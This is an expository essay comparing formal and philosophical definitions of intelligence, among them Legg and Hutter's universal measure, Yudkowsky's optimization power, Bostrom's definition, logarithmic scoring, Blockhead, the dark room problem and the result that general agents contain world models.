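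Planning also raises an agent's score, although the formula has no term for it. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb to the top for none. Sliding down on the next turn brings a much larger reward, so over the two turns climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will mostly stay at the bottom.

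Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then predicts the results of each course of action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but the best agent under this definition works entirely by predicting and planning. This is weaker support for making prediction and planning the core of intelligence than it may seem, because Legg and Hutter derived their formula from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI.

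### What the weights decide

Suppose there are only two environments. A coin game has a 2-bit program, so its weight is 1/4, and a maze has a 5-bit program, so its weight is 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing in the maze, so it scores 0.25. A generalist earns 0.6 in both and scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/32), or about 0.17. The specialist scores higher, which is an awkward result for a measure of general intelligence.

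The real sum has infinitely many environments, so a specialist fails in nearly all of them. How much this lowers its score depends on how much of the weight falls on the few environments it can handle. That weight depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because the same environment can have a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. On a second machine, for example, the maze might need 2 bits and the coin game 5.

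| | Coin game | Maze | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | **0.25** | 0.03 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.17 | **0.17** |

The ranking has reversed, although neither agent has changed. A theorem limits how far program lengths can differ between two reference machines, because each machine can run the other's programs using a translator of fixed length. But a 3-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of eight, as it does here. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

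Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be very large. On one of their machines, nearly all the weight falls on a single environment, where the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward. An agent that happens to choose heaven scores above 0.999, while any agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, however well it would have done in other environments.

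The choice of weights can even bring an agent that does nothing as close as desired to the top score. This works by giving most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but permanently cuts off all reward once the agent does anything else. Under this weighting, an agent can gain almost nothing by being clever.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for which machines are natural. One could require that the chosen machine run an ordinary machine's programs without much translation, but some rigged machines would still qualify. For example, a machine can deter the agent from acting whenever the agent could expect more than a thousandth of the maximum reward by staying idle, and still need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The requirement also assumes that somebody has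 already picked the ordinary machine.

The choice of reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, whereas switching from feet to metres never changes which of two rods is longer. Legg and Hutter described their measure as free of subjective criteria, but given Leike and Hutter's result, that is true only once everyone has agreed on a machine.

The result leaves open whether sensible machines give silly rankings, and a little evidence suggests they don't. Kolmogorov complexity, like the quantities in Chollet's formula, can't be computed exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents on a random sample of programs for one simple machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. It was the first and only machine they tried, so they probably didn't need to search for one that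 worked. But they were checking the measure against their own expectations, so the scores can't show that those expectations were right.

Legg and Hutter aren't sure how well a person would score on their measure, and think people might do no better than some machine learning programs. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and most environments with very short programs are nothing like everyday settings such as a kitchen or a conversation. A supporter of the human-fit standard could fairly treat such a result as evidence against the measure, since people are the clearest cases of what we call "intelligent".

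### Optimization power

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a measure that can be applied to one goal at a time, in two blog posts called *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Almost every way of arranging the atoms in a Toyota Corolla gives something that isn't a car, so whoever designed the Corolla hit a very small target. The measure is based on how small the target was. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

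$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets the best one, its optimization power is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If it gets the 32nd best, its optimization power is log₂ (1,024/32), or 5 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent gets, so an agent with 20 bits can get an outcome in about the top millionth.

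Simple counting works only if every outcome would be equally likely if the agent didn't act. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, uses a default distribution, which can represent what we would expect without the agent's action. Suppose the best of the 1,024 outcomes would have happened half the time anyway. Achieving it then takes 1 bit of optimization power, not 10. Choosing the default is a little like choosing a reference machine, since the result depends on the choice. But we often have good evidence about what happens when nobody interferes, and no comparable evidence about which machine is natural.

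The measure also requires us to know what the agent wants. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, the resulting sequence is one of about a billion possible sequences. We could credit the coin with 30 bits by claiming that it wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences only if doing so improves our predictions. We infer the preferences from some of the evidence, then check whether they help to predict the rest. The claim that Deep Blue is trying to win passes this test, because it lets us predict that Deep Blue will beat us even though we cannot predict its moves. The claim about the coin does not help us predict the next 30 tosses.

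In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, readers described cases where the measure gives odd scores. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure. Another reader compared a program that has to print ten million identical binary digits with one that has to print ten million binary digits encoding a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first goal, while a great many meet the second, so printing identical digits scores higher even though a beginner could write that program in a minute.

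Yudkowsky replied that printing identical digits seems easy only to a mind that sees the short solution immediately. A mind that had to try strings at random would find the song easier. He considers impressiveness a more complicated concept that has to be built out of optimization power. This defence is reasonable, but it means bits measure how rare a result is, not how hard it was to achieve.

Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from optimization power, partly because brute force can achieve a high score. As a reader of *Optimization* noted, trying every possibility is usually the best method when effort doesn't matter. Yudkowsky suggests dividing the power by the resources used, and he summarises intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By this standard, evolution is stupid because it used vastly more time and material than human engineers do, even though it produced the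 butterfly and they still can't.

Functionalists disagree about whether efficiency should count towards intelligence. Legg and Hutter leave it out and call their approach "unabashedly functional". They accept that an absurdly large lookup table would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. The same table would score very low on Yudkowsky's measure because it needs so many resources. Wang is closer to Yudkowsky, since he makes scarce resources part of his definition.

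Dividing by resources is difficult because hours, electricity and earlier training have no common unit. Dividing a logarithm can also give equal scores to performances that few people would consider equal. An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target in two hours gets about 10 bits per hour, and so does one that hits a one-in-a-thousand target in one hour. The term "cross-domain" has no formula, so Yudkowsky's measure gives much less guidance than Legg and Hutter's on how to compare a specialist with a generalist.

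### Bostrom's definition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence without a formula, as roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a given result. He wrote the definition for an argument about motivation, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be.

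Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from rationality because some philosophers think rationality requires more than skill at getting what one wants. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday, though he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be highly intelligent. For example, he might be extremely good at predicting which treatments will hurt and scheduling them for Tuesdays.

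This definition suits Bostrom's purpose of working out what different kinds of systems would do. A system that predicts and plans well can have a large effect on the world even if it fails every standard of good sense or morality. Someone deciding whose advice to take might need the richer concept of rationality.

According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses this definition alongside two others. One is the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do, and the other is a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness. The book therefore uses both a comparison with humans and a definition by function. A writer can use different working definitions for different purposes, but it is a mistake to establish something about intelligence in one sense and then rely on it in another.

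Bostrom's wording does badly on Carnap's criterion of exactness because it doesn't say how to compare a brilliant forecaster who plans poorly with a mediocre forecaster who plans well. But prediction and planning each have a mathematical theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares use both. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and "steering", by which they mean choosing actions that lead to some outcomes rather than others. Steering includes planning, design and getting round obstacles.

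### Scoring predictions

A good way of scoring predictions should give forecasters a reason to report what they really think. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an obvious scheme that fails to do this. Suppose we train an AI by asking how strongly it expects each possibility and rewarding it in proportion to the number it gave to whatever happened. It will learn to give a gigantic number to everything. Requiring the numbers to add up to 100 percent prevents this, but the AI will still learn to exaggerate.

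Suppose it estimates a 0.8 chance of rain. If it reports 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, it scores 0.8 on rainy days and 0.2 on dry ones, which averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 from dry days.) If it reports certainty of rain, it scores 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, which averages 0.8, so this scheme rewards false certainty more than honesty.

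The logarithmic score removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened receives ln *p*, the natural logarithm of *p*. The score is 0 for a correct prediction made with certainty and negative for everything else, so higher means closer to 0. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the average score is:

$$S(p) = q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

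For *q* = 0.8, different reports give these averages under the two schemes:

| Reported chance of rain | Average under the proportional score | Average under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | **−0.50** |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 1 | **0.80** | minus infinity |

A forecaster who reports 0.99 gains a little on rainy days but loses about 4.6 points on every dry one. The honest report is best whatever the value of *q*, because the average score stops rising where its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), equals zero, which happens only when *p* = *q*.

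Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it gives the same total however we divide a question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.8 chance to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, a 0.5 chance to dry ground, which makes a 0.4 chance of both. If both happen, scoring the questions separately gives ln 0.8 + ln 0.5, or about −0.92, and scoring them as one question gives ln 0.4, which is the same. So she can't improve her total by splitting a question. Developers use this score to train language models, and a model scores better the more probability it gave to the word that came next.

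Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that prediction is roughly objective. Two minds that start with the same information will tend to make the same predictions as they improve, because there is only one reality to check them against. Some of the mathematics behind AIXI supports this. Leike and Hutter point out that when an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the reference machine changes its number of errors by at most a constant. They show that agents have no such guarantee. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, so it can correct a bad starting assumption. But an agent that wrongly believes opening a door leads to disaster will never open it, and so may never discover the mistake.

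This objectivity applies to scores on a given set of questions, and somebody still has to choose the questions. One forecaster may be excellent on weather and poor on elections, and another the reverse. We can use the logarithmic score to compare them on each subject, but to say who is better at prediction in general, we have to decide how much each subject counts. The mathematics of scoring doesn't settle that, and Legg and Hutter faced the same problem with environments.

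Prediction and steering are also hard to separate in practice. A physicist who wants to predict how a new material will behave may need to design an experiment, and may find while building it that she needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next involves some steering. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that we can assess a mind's work under these two headings, not that the mind has a separate module for each.

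### Steering toward any goal

Prediction and steering can occur without a human-like mind, at least in narrow areas. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard toward checkmate better than any individual. To judge how well something steers, we need to know what outcome it is aiming for. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple pizza, only Bob has steered well.

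To show that the destination is a separate matter from skill, they appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing among lotteries, which are options with known chances of various outcomes. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
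- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B falls between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

If an agent meets all four conditions, we can assign each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

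$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of outcome $x_i$. Suppose Alice would be equally happy with a plain pizza or with a lottery that gives a 70 percent chance of pepperoni and a 30 percent chance of pineapple. If we set the utility of pepperoni at 1 and pineapple at 0, plain pizza has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between pepperoni and pineapple has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should choose the plain pizza over the coin toss.

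The theorem does not restrict the agent's goal, because all four conditions concern how preferences fit together, not what the agent prefers. Bob can set pineapple at 1 and pepperoni at 0 and meet every condition as well as Alice does. An agent that cared only about counting grains of sand could also meet them all.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that recovers both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares need. They say roughly that any agent pursuing some outcomes over others either wastes something or acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. They illustrate waste with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they were probably sour. If a rabbit later offered to fetch the grapes for almost nothing and the fox refused, he would have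 wasted either a chance to get grapes he wanted or the energy he spent jumping for grapes he didn't want.

Meeting the theorems' four conditions isn't enough to show that something steers well. A machine that does nothing but twitch has perfectly consistent preferences, and always satisfies them, if we say that it prefers twitching to everything else. Yudkowsky's requirement about the coin applies here too. A goal should count only if it helps us predict what the agent will do, especially when it has to change its methods to get the same result. Stockfish finds a new route to checkmate when its opponent blocks the old one, while the twitching machine never has to adjust.

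The definitions also disagree about an agent whose goal is the opposite of the one it is scored on. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that uses the same methods to get as little reward as possible. It predicts and plans as well as AIXI, and getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest. Legg and Hutter's formula gives this version the lowest score of any agent, because their environments set the goal and it works against that goal. By Bostrom's definition, or Yudkowsky and Soares's, it is as intelligent as AIXI but has the opposite goal.

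## Are prediction and planning enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, and Bostrom's definition is nearly the same. A definition this short could count things as intelligent that plainly aren't, or leave out something that every intelligent being needs. Testing it on difficult cases can show whether it does either.

### Wands, markets and chess

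Suppose a magic wand turns everything it touches into gold. Turning to gold is one of the least likely things that could happen to a teapot, so the wand has enormous optimization power by Yudkowsky's formula, but nobody would call it intelligent. The formula could be defended on the grounds that the wand lacks generality, if generality means the range of problems a system can solve on the way to a goal. The number of goals matters much less. The wand can't do anything about a teapot in a locked cupboard. Most people would call an imaginary AI intelligent if it learned metallurgy, negotiated with suppliers and designed a factory, even if its only goal was to make paperclips.

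A definition based purely on results is too wide because it counts the wand as intelligent. Requiring prediction and planning avoids this problem, since the wand doesn't anticipate anything or choose between actions.

Natural selection is a harder case, because it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems and so isn't narrow. Some people who equate intelligence with optimization accept that selection is intelligent, while others say this is only a metaphor. Selection can't plan. A mutation that does harm now won't spread just because it would be useful in a thousand generations. In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and comes back up. An engineer would have rerouted it, but selection could only adjust the arrangement giraffes inherited from short-necked ancestors.

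It is less clear whether natural selection can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares count wordless anticipations as predictions, and a mountain hare's coat turns white as the days shorten, often before any snow has fallen. If this counts as a prediction, selection does the predicting half of what intelligence does. A defender of the definition can respond by also requiring agency, meaning that a single system must observe the world, form the expectations and act on them. Selection wouldn't meet that condition, though the hare might.

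Yudkowsky and Soares use the stock market as an example of a narrow predictor. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they point out that a high share price today suggests good news in tomorrow's earnings report, because anyone who knows the price is wrong can get rich by correcting it. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years by investing in Bank of America, but he was outguessing the market about only one company. The market predicts prices without steering toward any of them, so it isn't a counterexample to a definition that involves both prediction and steering. A price combines facts that no single trader has, and people do talk about the intelligence of groups, so there is reason to doubt that all the intelligence belongs to the traders.

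The chess program Stockfish both predicts and plans. It works out how its opponent could reply to each move and chooses the move that leads to the best positions. It can only play chess, so a definition of *general* intelligence excludes it. Because it doesn't learn from its games and relies on its developers to improve it, Wang would deny that it has any intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't list learning as a separate condition, but generality seems to require it, because nobody could build in the knowledge for every task in advance.

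### A machine with every answer built in

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up stored replies. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep those replies consistent, they might always give the answer that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. At each turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that match the one so far and takes its reply from one of them at random.

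Block argues against the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant chess is no evidence of his intelligence.

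Whether Blockhead predicts and plans depends on whether only its replies count or also how it produces them. If only the replies count, it does both very well. If a system has to form expectations and compare options itself, Blockhead does neither, because its programmers did all of that before they switched it on. The comparison with engines can be used to support either reading. It seems to favour the first, since an engine can have any internal mechanism. But a wound-up spring that drives a toy car isn't an engine, because it only gives back the motion someone put in by winding it. A defender of the definition can likewise say that Blockhead only gives back the intelligence its programmers put in.

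Requiring the machine to learn wouldn't expose it during the test. One critic whom Block considers would ask it about this week's news, but Block answers that the programmers could have imitated someone who, like Robinson Crusoe, has heard no news for 25 years. If we explain a new card game, the machine will play it correctly, because its stored conversations include one with our explanation in it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept for the hour of the test, when its behaviour is faultless, but easier over a longer period, because the machine has nothing left to say once its stored conversations end.

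A more promising condition is that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without needing resources that multiply with every extra sentence. Block assumes there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid this kind of exponential growth.

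Block has two answers. First, a definition meant to capture the concept of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible, even if no one could build it. Second, the requirement to avoid a combinatorial explosion faces a problem on either of two readings. If a system only has to postpone the explosion long enough to pass the test, a cut-down table with some added tricks might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it.

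Block's first answer is strong against a definition meant to hold in every possible world, but much weaker against a working definition, which only has to be useful for the things we might meet or build. The dilemma is also weaker if efficiency comes in degrees. People may only postpone the combinatorial explosion, but they do it with about a kilogram and a half of brain, while Blockhead would need more matter than exists. Block is right, though, that anyone who adds a condition about resources no longer defines intelligence by outward behaviour alone. Yudkowsky, who divides optimization power by the resources used, has already accepted this.

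Block also describes a computer that works out the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and uses the results to control a robot. The computation doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, since the computer solves the same equations over and over. Block thinks the computer isn't doing philosophy and isn't intelligent. This example is less convincing than the toaster, because the simulation includes a working brain, and everything the philosopher does to anticipate and plan has a counterpart in it. Many functionalists would say the simulation contains a thinker.

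Block suggests that Blockhead lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more. A defender of the functional definition could propose that this richness consists of prediction and planning carried out by the system itself. Blockhead would then be a reason to word the definition more clearly, but not to change its criteria.

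### Why not stay in a dark room?

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that prediction is enough without planning. According to predictive processing theories, the mind's one core aim is to predict its own experience as accurately as possible. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, explain why this is puzzling. The surprise of an observation is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave it. This is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. Someone who sits in a silent, dark room and gives a probability of 0.99 to more darkness has a surprise of only about 0.01 at each moment that the darkness continues. Anyone whose sole aim was to minimise surprise should therefore go into such a room and stay there.

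People in a dark room would get hungry and leave, but it is unclear why an agent that cares only about prediction would do the same, since hunger there is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein pointed out that he would get more and more hungry and then die. A better explanation for leaving is that exploring the world now improves predictions later. Sun and Firestone accept that this explains some behaviour, but doubt that it explains why people dance, give to charity or ride rollercoasters.

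Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind much of this work, replied that dark rooms *are* surprising to creatures like us, because we don't expect to live in them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formally distinguishes minimising long-term surprise given the agent's own model of the world (*H*[*S*|*m*]) from seeking the surroundings that vary least (*H*[*S*]). If the agent's model gives only a 0.01 chance to being in darkness at noon, a dark noon has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the same answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that there is more to life than reducing surprise.

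But a good predictor revises its model. After a week in a dark room, the agent has evidence that it lives there, and it can remove the error by accepting this instead of leaving. So the theory needs some predictions that evidence can't change, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty". Klein doubts that people have any of the right kind, because someone who is fasting or on hunger strike changes what she expects to do. Sun and Firestone add that if we explain leaving the room by a prediction that we will leave it, we could explain any behaviour in the same way. They compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky objected that appealing to this kind of reward explained nothing, because it could be used to account for any behaviour.

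Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answered in *Controlled Optimism* that organisms have optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will stay at a healthy level, and hold them with varying degrees of confidence. A hunger striker is temporarily more confident in her political expectations than in her bodily ones. According to Sun and Firestone's *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, an optimist who predicts a full stomach but finds that she is hungry builds up prediction error, which she can reduce by making the prediction come true.

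In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead defended the reply from exploration. They argued that when an agent minimises its expected error over a long future, the mathematics includes a term that rewards gaining information. This makes the agent curious enough to leave the room, even if its errors rise for a while. The theory can then make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements, though they concede that it may not explain rollercoasters in detail.

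These replies get the agent out of the room, but the optimistic version seems to work by bringing goals back in. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, written by people sympathetic to Friston's approach, points out that the same "optimism" would keep an agent that likes dark rooms inside one. Whether the agent leaves therefore depends on which outcome it favours. If an agent keeps predicting a full stomach despite evidence that its stomach is empty, and this prediction makes it cook dinner, the prediction plays the same role as a desire. Van de Cruys and colleagues would mostly agree, since they see no essential difference between goals and predictions. But using one word for both is no reason to drop planning from the definition.

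The dark room is also a bigger problem for a theory of what minds aim at than for a definition of intelligence as an ability. Someone sitting in the dark may be able to predict elections very well, and a tester could find out by asking her. The room would raise her score only if she could choose which questions to answer. Chen's weather-forecasting system is better evidence that a definition based on prediction alone is too broad.

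### Predicting and benefiting

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap, then rents them out at harvest, when everyone needs one. Their predictions were equally good, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent.

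Chen divides prediction into two kinds. Reactive prediction is a quick response to something happening now, as when we see a pen rolling toward the edge of a table and know it will fall. Spontaneous prediction needs no trigger. For example, someone planning a trip to a museum in an unfamiliar city can work out that asking a local or using a map would help, and change the plan as she learns more. Chen would test the reactive kind by allowing one fast answer, and the spontaneous kind by allowing plenty of time.

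The ability to benefit, which Chen calls "gainability", also has two parts: thinking up possible actions and judging how good their results would be. The first part is how Chen fits creativity into the definition. A student who finds ten solutions to a problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds two. Chen adds that a person with many good ideas for what to do could count as highly intelligent even if her predictions were rather poor.

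A tester could measure both halves of the definition in a simulated world. In Chen's example, a person or robot has to do the laundry with a weather forecast of known accuracy. The tester measures prediction by asking when it would be best to hang the clothes outside and when to bring them in, and measures the benefit by checking how wet the clothes are at the end.

The benefit has to come from the prediction, so winning the lottery doesn't count. Neither does the wand's success, since the wand predicts nothing. This is an advantage over definitions based only on results. But gains also depend on what a person owns. A poor farmer might foresee the harvest and think of renting out presses, but be unable to pay the deposit. She is no less intelligent than someone who could pay it, so a tester should score the quality of her plan, not her profit.

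Chen's definition also leaves unclear who has to benefit. Chen says that working hard for one's family can be intelligent even without personal gain, because people can value other things above their own welfare. "Benefit" then means success by the agent's own standards, which is very close to steering. Yet Chen denies that the AI agents businesses now use are intelligent, partly because they have no benefit of their own to pursue. If a father's plans for his children can count, it is hard to see why a program's plans for its user can't. The definition is too narrow if "benefit" is read strictly, but on a looser reading it is roughly the one Yudkowsky and Soares already had, plus a useful reminder that success should come from foresight.

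### One capacity or two?

An economist who understands markets well enough to forecast the effect of a tax might still make a poor finance minister, so skill at prediction doesn't guarantee skill at steering. Like Yudkowsky and Soares's physicist, she has to do some planning to forecast well, since she must decide which data to collect. But we can score her forecasts without scoring her plans, which is enough reason to list prediction and steering separately.

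Being good at steering can also require the ability to predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. He proposed that a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without learning a representation of its surroundings.

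The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of possible situations, where the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any situation to any other, and the chances of each action's results never change. A goal is a chain of steps that the agent has to complete in order, or a choice between several chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest chain. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent, where *δ* is the maximum failure rate.

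Let *P* be the true chance that a certain action, taken in a certain situation, leads to a certain result. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of it, $\hat{P}$, just from the actions that the agent chooses when given different goals. The error is at most:

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent never does worse than the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and at most 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. A failure rate of 0.5 raises the limit at depth 51 only to about 0.14. So an agent that handles very long goals must have an accurate model even if it fails fairly often.

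The proof offers the agent choices that are rather like bets. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most *k* times in 20 presses, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first move must show which of the two it is going for. A perfect agent will choose the more likely one. If it chooses "more than 13" when *k* is 13, but "at most 14" when *k* is 14, we can infer without pressing the button ourselves that the chance of the door opening is about 14/20, or 0.7.

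Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem show only that a consistent agent acts *as if* it had certain beliefs, and those beliefs might be false. As Richens and colleagues point out, we could probably fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Their own result is about the true probabilities in the agent's environment, and it applies regardless of how the agent was designed or trained.

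The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that if every goal has to be met by the next step, nobody can work out the probabilities of outcomes from even a perfect agent's choices. Roughly, such an agent has to know which action is more likely to work, but this doesn't reveal how likely either one is to work. A model becomes necessary when goals take several steps, which is also when planning becomes useful.

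Real agents usually fail completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents in a random artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every length. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities of each action's outcomes with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, though they come from a very small world.

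Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to worlds they can't fully see, as long as the failure rate is below one half. He also showed that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that far fewer goals are then needed. Oddly, even an agent that can't tell any situation from any other must know the true chances, because the theorem defines its goals by what really happens and not by what the agent sees. Such an agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness could also make the result false.

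*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that people use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, it means a set of probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's choices. They say clearly that they haven't shown that the agent uses these probabilities to plan. A version of Blockhead with a stored action for every goal and every situation would meet the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model in this sense without using it to plan.

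Even so, the result shows that an agent skilled at steering toward many goals with several steps must have predictive information, at least in worlds like these. An agent can predict well without being able to steer, so a functionalist who wanted the simplest possible definition might keep only steering. But that definition would give the economist no credit for her forecasts, which are why most people would call her intelligent. Including both prediction and steering fits ordinary usage better and makes the definition only slightly more complex.

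### Learning, new concepts and understanding

Reflection on one's own goals aside, three abilities might still be missing from the definition: efficient learning, forming new concepts and understanding.

If we score only the final result, as in the tests Chollet objects to, we leave out learning. Suppose a trick coin always lands heads. Ann gives heads a probability of 0.5 for five tosses, then switches to 0.99. Bob takes a hundred tosses to make the same switch. After a hundred tosses, they would score the same on the next one, but their total logarithmic scores from the beginning would be about −4.4 for Ann and −69 for Bob. So efficient learning reduces to prediction, as long as we start scoring before the learning begins. Chen similarly treats learning efficiency as how quickly a system's predictions become accurate. We still have to know what Ann and Bob knew beforehand, because Ann may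 have already seen the coin.

New concepts are harder to score. Before anyone had the concept of a virus, nobody could assign a probability to the claim that a virus causes measles, so anyone writing a list of test questions at the time would have left it out. The concept later led to better predictions about who would fall ill and better ways to prevent illness. This suggests that forming concepts is part of predicting and planning well, and that testers can measure its benefits only if they wait long enough and ask new questions.

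A definition based on prediction alone would be too narrow to cover mathematical proof. If everyone is already 99 percent sure that a conjecture is true, a proof barely improves their score for predicting it, though finding the proof may take great intelligence. The two-part definition covers this case because it includes steering, and finding a proof is a goal that very few sequences of symbols would meet.

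Understanding is the strongest candidate for something general intelligence might need beyond prediction and planning. If two dials in a factory always move together, a manager could learn to meet every production target without knowing which dial drives the other. That would matter as soon as someone disconnected a dial. Richens and colleagues show more generally that an agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment and still not know which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Drawing on earlier work by Richens and Everitt, they conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

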